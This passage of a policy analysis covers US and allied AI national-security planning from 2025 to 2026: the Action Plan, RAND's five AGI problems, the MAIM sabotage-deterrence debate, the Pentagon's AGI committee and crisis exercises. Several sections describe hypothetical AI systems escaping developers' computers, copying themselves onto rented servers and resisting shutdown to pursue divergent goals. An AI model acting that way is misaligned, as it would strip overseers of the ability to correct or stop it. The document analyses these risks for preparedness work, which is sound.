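| Van Beek | Consultation of religious communities | Flourishing | OSTP and Faith Office | Advisory council | No |
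| Van Beek | Tracking of jobs lost to AI | Work | Labor Department | State-by-state reports | Partly: a research hub, with no state breakdown |
| IFP | Special Compute Zones | Security | Energy Department and a new "czar" | Faster permits in return for security | Partly: the permits without the bargain |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Reports from leading developers | Security | None | Revival of part of Biden's order | No |
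| Foundation for American Innovation | Help for workers whom AI displaces | Work | Labor Department | Guidance under existing law | Yes, in somewhat different terms |
| Federation of American Scientists | Incident reporting hub | Public trust | NIST, as an example | Voluntary reports | Partly: sharing of cyber threats |
| Lehane | Relief from state AI laws | Competition with China | Commerce Department | Voluntary partnership and preemption | Partly: pressure through federal funding |
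| Lehane | Protection for training on copyrighted work | Competition with China | None | Diplomacy and intervention in lawsuits | No |
| Anthropic | Government testing of powerful models | Security | AI Safety Institute and NIST | Tests in partnership with developers | Yes |
| Anthropic | Control of H20 exports | Security | Commerce Department | Export rule | No |

NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

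### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are to accelerate innovation, build infrastructure, and lead in international diplomacy and security, as reproduced in a Georgetown University archive (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Each pillar consists mainly of recommended actions, which usually have a named lead agency but no deadline or budget.

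The actions on frontier models gave CAISI the leading role. It would test the most capable systems for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, "in partnership with frontier AI developers". It would also examine Chinese models for censorship and back doors, and help other agencies run their own tests. The drafters admitted that engineers often can't explain why a model produces a given answer, and recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), control and robustness. None of these actions requires a developer to submit a model or delay a release.

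Under the plan's incident-response measures, NIST would work with industry to give emergency teams standards and equipment for failures of AI systems. The government's cybersecurity agency would revise its playbooks, and the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre to share information about AI-related threats with operators of critical infrastructure. These steps would help a hospital or power company after an attack. The plan does not specify who could order a developer to shut down a system that people had lost control of.

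For workers, America's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department, which would publish recurring analyses and plan for effects ranging from small to large. The statistical agencies would use data they already collected to study job creation, displacement and wages. The Labor Department would also fund rapid retraining with available discretionary money. Most of these measures would be worth taking whether the effects proved small or large. They would help the government notice mass displacement, but a household whose earner had lost a job would still depend on existing benefits.

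The plan also leaves out copyright and AGI, although OpenAI and the Foundation for American Innovation had both told OSTP that AGI was approaching. It contains no visa measures, although IFP had requested easier visas for foreign AI researchers and the Federation of American Scientists had requested a new visa for founders of AI companies. The introduction repeats the order's three aims, including human flourishing, but the pillars speak of flourishing only for private-sector innovation and free speech.

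### What officials carried out

The plan set no schedule for reporting progress, so work inside agencies can go unnoticed, but some steps have clear dates. On the day the plan was published, Trump signed orders on data-centre permits, exports of American AI and political neutrality in the models that agencies buy. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that the permits order also revoked a Biden order on AI infrastructure. The Foundation for American Innovation had asked for that Biden order to be replaced. On 26 September, OSTP followed another of the plan's recommendations by asking the public which federal rules were holding AI back, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

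CAISI also began evaluations quickly. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses in their systems that CAISI's testers had helped find. On 30 September CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, which covered security flaws and the repetition of Chinese government narratives.

Progress on jobs and incidents was more preliminary. On 26 August 2025 the Labor Department told states that they could spend federal training money on AI literacy. This is part of the plan's workforce agenda, but it doesn't measure how many jobs AI replaces. In December NIST issued a first draft of guidance on cybersecurity for AI, including how organisations should respond to attacks.

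The administration went further than the plan on state laws. In July the plan had recommended steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws". Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order's opening sentence justifies American leadership by "national and economic security and dominance" and no longer mentions flourishing (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

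### Whether framing shaped the outcome

The record doesn't directly show whether respondents who spoke of security won and those who spoke of flourishing lost, because OSTP made every respondent agree that officials could reuse its text without attribution. The pattern of successes and failures offers some evidence, though six replies are a small sample.

Van Beek, writing for the Future of Life Institute, wrote about protecting the presidency, religious liberty and freedom from ideological agendas, all themes the administration had adopted. But the plan took up none of his requests for a moratorium, off-switches, a persuasion ban or a religious council.

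Security arguments also failed when they conflicted with the administration's other aims. The H20 chip is the clearest case, since three of the six respondents made nearly the same request about it on the same ground. The Commerce Department restricted the chip in April 2025, but by mid-July, days before the plan appeared, it had told Nvidia to expect licences. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China. There was also a security argument for researcher visas, but they conflicted with the administration's aim of restricting immigration.

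Many of the requests that succeeded matched policies already under way. Trump had issued orders on energy and deregulation before anyone replied, and Anthropic's letter praised his "Day 1" work on energy supply before asking for more of it. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company later wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its reply. The recommendations may have matched the reply without Anthropic having changed anybody's mind. The same post still asked for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers, two areas where it had disagreed with the administration. OpenAI (2025) told OSTP in October that it was pleased the plan treated chips, data, talent and energy as national resources.

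The administration did support some compulsory security rules for grant recipients and exporters, though not for AI developers. The plan would require research institutions with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it called for tighter export controls on parts for chipmaking machines.

The AI Safety Institute is the best evidence that framing made a difference. Its future was uncertain in early 2025, after Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI race. IFP advised giving the institute an explicit national security mission, and the Foundation for American Innovation advised separating catastrophic risks from "AI ethics". From June, under its new name, CAISI, the institute concentrated on security and competition, much as the two think tanks had suggested. But Anthropic and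 the Federation of American Scientists also wanted to keep the institute, and OpenAI suggested reworking it. An administration friendly to the industry might have kept it because of the companies' support alone.

How a proposal was framed may have influenced who got the task more than whether anyone did it. IFP and the Federation of American Scientists both proposed a large project to understand the inner workings of AI models and compared it to the Human Genome Project. The federation's main reason was public trust, while IFP stressed military uses and suggested coordinating the work through defence agencies. The plan put DARPA in charge, on the grounds that unpredictable models were hard to use in defence.

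It is harder to tell whether the labour requests influenced the plan. The plan's guidance on dislocated workers and rapid-response funds closely resembles what the Foundation for American Innovation had requested, and it required neither a new law nor new money. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the plan at OSTP, joined the foundation as a senior fellow after leaving the government in August 2025. The resemblance may come from views they already shared rather than from the foundation's reply.

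## 2025: the national security case and the Pentagon's committee on general intelligence

The Action Plan did not mention AGI, but defence lawmakers had already begun asking about it. On 25 March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel, chaired by Mike Rounds, about five problems that AGI would create. Rounds introduced his bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI four months later, and a version of it became law in December. The law settled who in the Pentagon should think about AGI, but not whether the United States should try to stay ahead of China, sabotage its most dangerous projects or bargain with it.

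### RAND's five problems

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) used AGI to mean human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Mitre did not predict when it would arrive. He asked the senators what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced a model that could match a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

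Such a model might produce what Mitre called a wonder weapon, a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive advantage. His example was a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not launch one in return. Fear of retaliation normally restrains an attacker, and this weapon would remove that fear. Other countries would then hurry to build the same weapon.

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave a reason to expect such surprises. They compared two ways of looking for a new method of factoring large numbers, which could break widely used codes. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of about a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Even if each of the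 agents' attempts were far worse than the mathematicians', the agents would still be the better choice, as long as answers are easy to check. These figures are illustrations, not experimental results, and the answers to some military questions, such as whether a war plan would work, are not easy to check.

Mitre's second problem, a systemic shift, would develop more slowly, as armed forces adopted AGI. He drew on the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. AGI could change the balance between forces that hide and forces that search for them, or between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones. If AI made submarines much easier to find, for example, a country that kept its nuclear missiles on them would become less secure even if its rivals built no new weapons. Military equipment changes too slowly to keep up with such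 shifts. Generous and his co-authors point out that the US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century.

The third problem is that an AI system could act as a "malicious mentor" to people without expertise, explaining each step of making a dangerous weapon and why it matters. Mitre acknowledged that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, but AI agents might also carry out some of the steps. In November 2025 Generous and colleagues wrote that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the nation's survival, but that they had found no satisfactory defence in case that changed. Safeguards inside models break easily, models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones, and the United States cannot control what other countries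 release.

In the fourth problem, the AI system itself becomes an independent actor, which Mitre called an artificial entity. A system with advanced programming skills might escape its developers' computers and operate across the internet. If its objectives differed from those of its developers, it would have an incentive to resist being turned off, because it could not achieve its objectives once it was off. Deterrence may not work against such a system, because governments deter people and other governments by threatening something they value, and a rogue system might value nothing that a government could threaten.

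Instability, the fifth problem, could arise before anyone had built AGI. A government's beliefs about a rival's progress could matter as much as the progress itself. A government that wrongly thought its rival was months from a decisive system might attack to stop the rival from completing it.

Mitre objects to relying on either a Manhattan Project or a moratorium because a remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. A crash programme to get a wonder weapon first would add to instability and leave developers less time to ensure that people could control the result, while a moratorium meant to prevent a rogue system could let a rival get the wonder weapon. Smaller measures can conflict in the same way. Secrecy keeps a laboratory's methods from China, but it also leaves Chinese analysts guessing how far the laboratory has got, and they may overestimate its progress. Keeping a model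 with strong biological skills from the public hinders terrorists, but it may also hinder scientists working on vaccines.

Mitre told RAND that leaders should at least follow the technology closely enough to avoid surprise, and let military cyber operators experiment with the most advanced models. Leaders would have little reason to regret either measure, but neither helps a president decide whether to speed up the country's programme or avoid alarming a rival.

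### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in the same month as Mitre's testimony, offered an answer to that choice. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also included keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive with China.

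They argue that if only one country had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that overwhelmed every other country, perhaps including weapons that made nuclear deterrence useless. If it lost control of the system, other countries would also be in danger. Both risks would give its rivals a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded, and they would not rely on the country's promises of peaceful aims.

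Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals would also have the means to sabotage a bid for superintelligence. Leading AI projects need data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A rival could begin by covertly sabotaging a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. In their view, no government would openly bid for superintelligence, because every government would expect this response.

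The proposal singles out one activity to deter: fully automated AI R&D, in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "intelligence recursion" and think it is the most likely way for a country to turn a small lead into dominance, and also a likely way to lose control. A country could therefore avoid sabotage by keeping people in charge of its AI research, and would not have to stop the research.

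RAND analysts doubted that the threat would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the objections that he and two colleagues had made to the proposal. Because computing is dispersed, an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country, which neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. A country that reached superintelligence unnoticed could then use it to block the attack meant to stop it. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a mistake could start the war that deterrence was supposed to prevent.

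Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most of these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Their plan would reduce them through warnings, limited sabotage before severe sabotage, talks about which activities are unacceptable and, eventually, inspections. They also denied that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them, although they have not defined "sufficiently". The comparison only partly answers the objection about visibility, because a national blackout is obvious, while a laboratory can hand its research over to AI without any outward sign. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats this as the proposal's central weakness.

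One critic, David Abecassis, argued that fully automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give months to years. These are all forecasts of a process that no one has yet observed.

Attribution was also in dispute. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argued that a country might not be able to tell who had attacked its project. Hendrycks and Khoja responded that the saboteur's identity doesn't matter, because the prospect of sabotage discourages the builder whoever carries it out. That is true of the decision to build, but a government whose data centre has just failed may still want to retaliate, and it could target the wrong country if it can't identify the saboteur.

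MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence, which held because neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to strike back. MAIM holds only while each side's AI projects remain easy to damage, so better security weakens it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) credits the approach with slowing both sides down, whereas a race would speed both up. But it warns that if laboratories became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. American policy was heading that way, since the fiscal 2026 NDAA ordered tougher security for the Pentagon's AI contractors. Better security would make American models harder for China to steal, but also harder to sabotage covertly.

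Mazarr would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI programme. The United States would also gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, spread out and protect its data centres, and prepare power grids, hospitals and the public for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly puts resilience ahead of either winning the race or restricting it.

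Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so he sees no single moment when a rival would be tempted to strike. If he is right, threats of sabotage add danger for little benefit. But promises of restraint may not last if automated research can turn a lead of a few months into dominance. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress gives some support to this faster scenario, but the estimated speedup falls far short of the sudden leap that would make sabotage seem urgent.

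### Protect, promote, prepare

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to AI specialists in Washington, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall (2025) said the United States had perhaps 1,000 days to prepare. He thought war on the way to AGI was a real possibility, but he called talk of bombing data centres irresponsible. He distinguished the race with China for economic and military power, which he wanted the United States to win, from humanity's race to make superintelligence safe before someone built it. He thought confusing the two invited catastrophe.

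His programme had three pillars:

- "Protect" meant tighter export controls, checks on the customers of cloud computing companies, defences against attacks on laboratories and their scientists, and research on keeping AI under control, with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project.
- "Promote" meant faster military adoption, more power plants and data centres, and sales of American AI to allies. Beall wanted the Defense Department to be twice as lethal at half the cost.
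- "Prepare" meant openness between laboratories and the government, classified tests for weapons uses and loss of control, warning signs of foreign AGI programmes, an AGI treaty with China and plans to nationalise AI development if it threatened the constitutional order.

Beall said these pillars formed "our pathway to human flourishing". He did not define flourishing, and nothing in the programme concerned jobs, health or relationships. The programme would serve flourishing by preventing war and catastrophe and by preserving constitutional government. Most people need these to live well, but supporters of almost any security policy could say it serves flourishing, so the claim does little to help choose between policies.

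The pillars also conflict with each other. China would have to accept a treaty from a country that was restricting Chinese access to chips, building up its own armed forces and trying to sell AI to as much of the world as possible. Beall argued that the Cold War superpowers had competed while also stepping back from nuclear war. Their arms agreements worked partly because each side could count the other's missiles, and he did not explain how the United States and China would check each other's AI projects.

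### From S. 2604 to section 1535

Rounds proposed a much smaller measure on 31 July 2025. His bill, S. 2604, would have required the defence secretary to set up a committee of senior officials to study AGI and plan for it. Mitre's testimony may have encouraged him, but the 2024 Senate roadmap had already included a request for AGI planning. House and Senate negotiators put a revised version of the bill in the compromise NDAA, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported, and the act became law on 18 December.

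| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| First duty | Analyse where current AI models and related technologies are heading | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, and for reducing their risks |
| Number of duties | Five | Six |
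| Resources | Needs, with options such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Guardrails for human decisions, and an assessment of people's ability to override AI |
| Meetings | No schedule | At least one every three months |

The new first duty is the most important change, because a policy has to set out what officials should do, whereas a committee that begins by analysing trends may never get further. The new name also makes the committee's work less dependent on agreement that AGI has arrived, although AGI remains in the text. Without Rounds's definition, DefenseScoop explained AGI using one from IBM, which requires AI to match people "across any task". Rounds's definition had required only most cognitive tasks.

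The deputy defence secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The law also names as members the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, the under secretaries for research, intelligence, finance and equipment purchasing, and the chief digital and AI officer. These officials can shift funds and give orders. The defence secretary can add others from within the department, but the law gives no seat to CAISI, the State Department or the Labor Department.

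Besides writing the policy, the committee has five duties under section 1535:

- forecast how AI models, chips and other technologies could lead to AGI over several time horizons
- assess how adversaries might develop and use advanced AI, including any pursuit of AGI
- study how putting advanced AI into military networks would affect future commanders
- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with measurable goals and safeguards for human decisions
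- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to counter it

These duties cover some of RAND's problems better than others. The committee must look for wonder weapons in an adversary's hands and for systemic shifts in how armed forces fight. Its work on human override deals with the Pentagon's own systems, but the law does not mention a rogue system that escapes from a private laboratory. It also does not require the committee to consider how China would react to American adoption, which is central to the problem of instability. The members could take up both subjects under their broad duty to write a policy.

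The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on 31 December 2027, unless Congress extends it.

Basumallik and colleagues, in a July 2026 commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, thought the committee could make the Pentagon prepare for AGI when more immediate business would otherwise come first. The department had used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems. But Congress gave this one no dedicated staff or budget. It might meet only three or four times before the report was due, depending on when it first met. Its busy members might also send subordinates, who could write an acceptable report while leaving the hardest disagreements for later.

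The law set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for creating the committee. As of 30 June, Basumallik and co-authors had found no public sign that it existed or had met. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce the committee or tell Congress about it. The same Act does require the team that assesses the Pentagon's AI models to brief lawmakers within 30 days of major milestones. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on his plans for the committee, and suggested that it focus on competition with China.

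The June 2026 security memorandum gave the Pentagon until early October to revise how it buys the most advanced models, almost four months before the committee's report on how to govern them was due. The 11 months the committee will have left after the report may matter more. It can use them to revise its policy and put it into practice, but it will have no further deadline to meet, so Basumallik and colleagues advised Congress to keep asking for hearings and briefings.

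### The objection to racing

Much of this planning assumes that the United States and China are racing towards AGI and that the first to arrive will gain a lasting advantage. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, disputes this, arguing that AI improves continuously and that no threshold confers permanent power. The American lead in frontier models had shrunk from more than a year to two or three months despite export controls. Chinese companies were competing on price and wide use. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot had more than 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 700 million downloads.

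Downloads don't show how much work people do with a model, so the figures are weak evidence that China is ahead in putting AI to use. The military argument is stronger. Certifying a supplier and its model for the American armed forces can take more than a year, by which time newer models are on the market. A country that trained the best model but took a year to issue it to its forces could be worse off than one that quickly issued a slightly weaker model. Mitre similarly said that adoption had historically mattered more than invention.

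Other writers reach the same view for different reasons. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observes that new weapons have usually spread to other countries able to build them, and expects AI capabilities to spread faster because software is relatively easy to copy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, while many security officials see it as a sprint to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, would judge a country by its benefits from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country could have the best models and still fall behind.

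The Cipher Brief's second complaint is that the race leaves out workers. The article proposes a law to support people whose jobs AI replaces, modelled on the GI Bill, which paid for Second World War veterans' education and helped them with housing. Citing World Bank data, it says AI puts 60 per cent of American workers at risk of displacement. That probably overstates the danger, since the International Monetary Fund's similar figure also counted jobs that AI might only assist. But the criticism of the security plans does not depend on that figure, because none of the Pentagon committee's six duties concerns civilian jobs and Beall's three pillars include nothing for people who lose their jobs.

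The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a defence think tank that puts keeping the lead in AI first, replies that China is behind in foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and in the hardware to run advanced AI. China would therefore benefit from any agreement that slowed everyone else while it tried to speed up. NIPP agrees with the critics that AI is a general-purpose technology, but draws the opposite conclusion about restraint. It thinks governments cannot count and cap AI as they can missiles, because AI runs through a whole industrial base.

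In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth put the case more bluntly, writing that "speed wins". The best argument for speed is that a lead might compound. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI systems which help to build better systems could turn a temporary lead into a durable one. If so, a lead of two or three months could be decisive, and the gradual spread of past weapons would be a poor guide to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's argument but use it to justify deterring a bid for dominance, because a rival that accepts the argument has every reason to sabotage the leader.

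None of this addresses the complaint about workers. Someone who gives priority to the lead in AI could argue that Congress can help displaced workers after job losses appear, while a country that falls decisively behind may never catch up. That argument would justify dealing with security first, but not neglecting the other work.

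## Late 2025 to 2026: exercises, scenarios and triggers for events nobody can date

Governments usually decide which disasters to prepare for first by estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. They have no agreed estimate of likelihood for transformative AI. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the next century, and they change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys taken a year apart. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, it may arrive before governments finish much of the preparation they are considering.

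A better forecast would be of limited help. An official who learns that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving by some date still doesn't know whether a testing law would change the outcome. Sarma and his co-authors would rather treat AGI the way defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. Planners prepare for that war because it is plausible and would do great damage, without first agreeing how probable it is.

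Planning for one expected disaster can fail when a slightly different one arrives. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the virus, as happened with COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue against preparing for a few favoured AI scenarios. Some AI harms might also come with little warning, because new abilities can emerge abruptly in training.

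### Rehearsing the crisis

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers responding to an invented crisis. RAND's "Infinite Potential" series simulates the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to transformative AI. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players work out what the event means and recommend a response.

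Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 two-hour sessions on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players a session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, so many of them would not be making the decisions in a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with players closer to those decisions. There was one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

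Players in the Viral Uplift scenario faced a biological crisis that AI had made possible. They thought that containing advanced AI capabilities would probably fail, according to ThinkTankWeekly's short summary of the results, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026). They consistently preferred resilience, including more medical countermeasures, partnerships with companies and better detection of threats. In their paper of the same title, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) propose that the government build the capabilities to monitor the spread of dangerous AI, strengthen biological surveillance and expand intelligence work, with playbooks for using them.

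Biological surveillance would be worth having for natural outbreaks alone. The players' pessimism about containment is weak evidence about controls that a government might impose before anyone releases a dangerous model, because opening the session with a biological crisis makes containment look late.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, ran a different kind of exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day in March 2025. They discussed possible futures rather than playing out a single crisis. The organisers, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, had combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers to get 30 possible worlds in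 2030. They chose five:

- AI Stall: progress almost stops, but companies keep adopting existing systems and criminals keep misusing them.
- Precarious Precipice: AI outperforms people at many tasks, job losses are heavy, and one breakthrough might lead to superintelligence.
- Hypercompetition: two or more companies or countries control superintelligent systems and might go to war.
- Hyperpower: one company or country controls the only superintelligence and could use it to rule everyone else.
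- Rogue Superintelligence: nobody controls it.

The organisers favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them. Two of the five assume that people can control a superintelligence. The organisers considered such control highly unlikely on a short timescale, but included both cases because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota concluded that governments must prepare now for AGI or superintelligence arriving within five years, and that even a 5 per cent chance of this would justify making plans. They divided policies into "no regrets" actions, which are useful in most of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which are needed to prevent the worst outcome in one scenario. The no-regrets actions include retraining and income support for displaced workers, which the American security plans of 2025 mostly left out. Governments would normally carry out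 the no-regrets actions and only plan the bets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want both in place as soon as possible, because a government might not have time to act on a plan once it knew which scenario it was in.

But some of the bets conflict. For AI Stall they recommend removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, and for Precarious Precipice they recommend international limits, if needed, on how far societies automate. A government can write both plans but can't fully carry out both, so their claim that acting now would cost relatively little is more convincing for plans and backup systems than for limits on adoption.

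The workshop had little visible effect on Canadian policy, though officials may have used it in unpublished work. Canada's AI strategy of June 2026 covered the economic benefits of adoption at length but did not mention security or military concerns, according to Policy Forum Politique (2026), a series on Canadian national security. The same issue notes that more than 30 MPs and senators had called superintelligence a national security priority.

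None of these exercises can show how likely a crisis is. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, and the crisis occurred in all four because the designers had written it in. *Foresight on AI* (2026), by Policy Horizons Canada, the government foresight unit that helped run the Ottawa discussions, presents its scenarios "not as predictions, but as tools" for questioning assumptions. Exercises are better at finding gaps in a response. Players may discover that two departments each expected the other to call the AI company, or that nobody had the legal power to close a data centre. If several groups make the same choice, that is also some evidence of how real officials might react.

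### Listing what a government must be able to do

The choice of scenarios can distort the plans based on them. In the mid-2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios the United States used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the government drew from them. Mengesha and colleagues, who worked in a research programme run by the non-profit Arcadia Impact, try to reduce this bias by deliberately spreading their scenarios across four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they pick three features with two possible values each and look for a scenario to fit each combination. The features for biological threats are whether anyone intends the harm, whether the user is authorised, and whether few or many people have access to the AI.

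They then list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with its object, such as "contain" with "deployment". Assessors check each capability against every scenario by answering three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for it? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Would the response fail without it? They also rate from 1 to 3 how much the capability would help (E) and how much harm using it would do to others (X).

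The assessors keep these ratings separate so that a government can apply whichever rule fits its aims. Under the no-regrets rule, a capability's score is the number of scenarios in which it is needed, helps at least partly (E ≥ 2) and does no severe harm (X ≤ 2). A government that wanted insurance against catastrophe would count only severe scenarios in which nothing else could replace the capability. Neither rule uses the probability of a scenario.

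Take the power to make cloud companies stop running a suspect program. The table applies it to four invented cases.

| Case | Would the power help? | Could officials improvise it? |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model copies itself onto rented servers | A great deal, if investigators find every copy | Probably not, because they need legal authority and contacts at cloud companies |
| Criminals use a downloadable model to attack hospitals | Partly, because they can move to their own computers | Perhaps, through existing police and cybersecurity agencies |
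| Terrorists have already used a model to design a virus | Hardly, because they no longer need the model | It makes little difference |
| Officials use the government's own AI to stay in power unlawfully | Only if someone outside their group controls the power | No |

Preparing the power is worthwhile for the first case, but the third case needs vaccines and laboratories. The fourth case shows a weakness in the method, because assessors ask when a "good-faith government" would use a capability and so may overlook how a bad-faith government would use it.

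Mengesha and colleagues piloted the method on only 13 of the capabilities, rated each at most twice and did most of the rating themselves, so they treat the numbers as illustrations. Loss of control looked hardest to handle. Some of those scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, and one missing capability could make the whole response fail. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control, against 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more.

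Coordination ranked near the top under most rules, so the researchers advise governments to choose a lead agency in advance for each kind of crisis and to check which officials already have working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps require few resources. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model. A government that took only these two steps might organise its response well and still be unable to end the crisis.

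The approach is most useful for risks that official rankings leave out. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. They cite sources from 2018 and 2021, so the current limits may differ. Under a two-year limit, a danger expected in 2030 would not enter the assessment until 2028, and a law that took four years from then to pass and implement would come two years late. The likelihood floor is hard to apply to a rogue AI system, because officials have no past cases from which to estimate the chance of one. They can still ask whether anyone could trace such a system and shut it down.

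The method assigns no probabilities and counts every scenario equally, so its results depend on which scenarios are included. Adding more cyberattacks to the collection, for example, would raise the score of every capability that helps against them. The method also doesn't determine when a government should pay for a capability it might never use.

### Matching triggers to the harm

A trigger ties a prepared measure to something officials can observe, so they don't have to predict when it will happen. Several AI companies use a version of this, promising to apply specified safeguards if a model shows a specified dangerous ability. These promises bind only the company that makes them, and competition weakens them. Mengesha and colleagues found that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Under Anthropic's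 February 2026 policy, any slowdown depends on rivals taking measures that Anthropic can verify.

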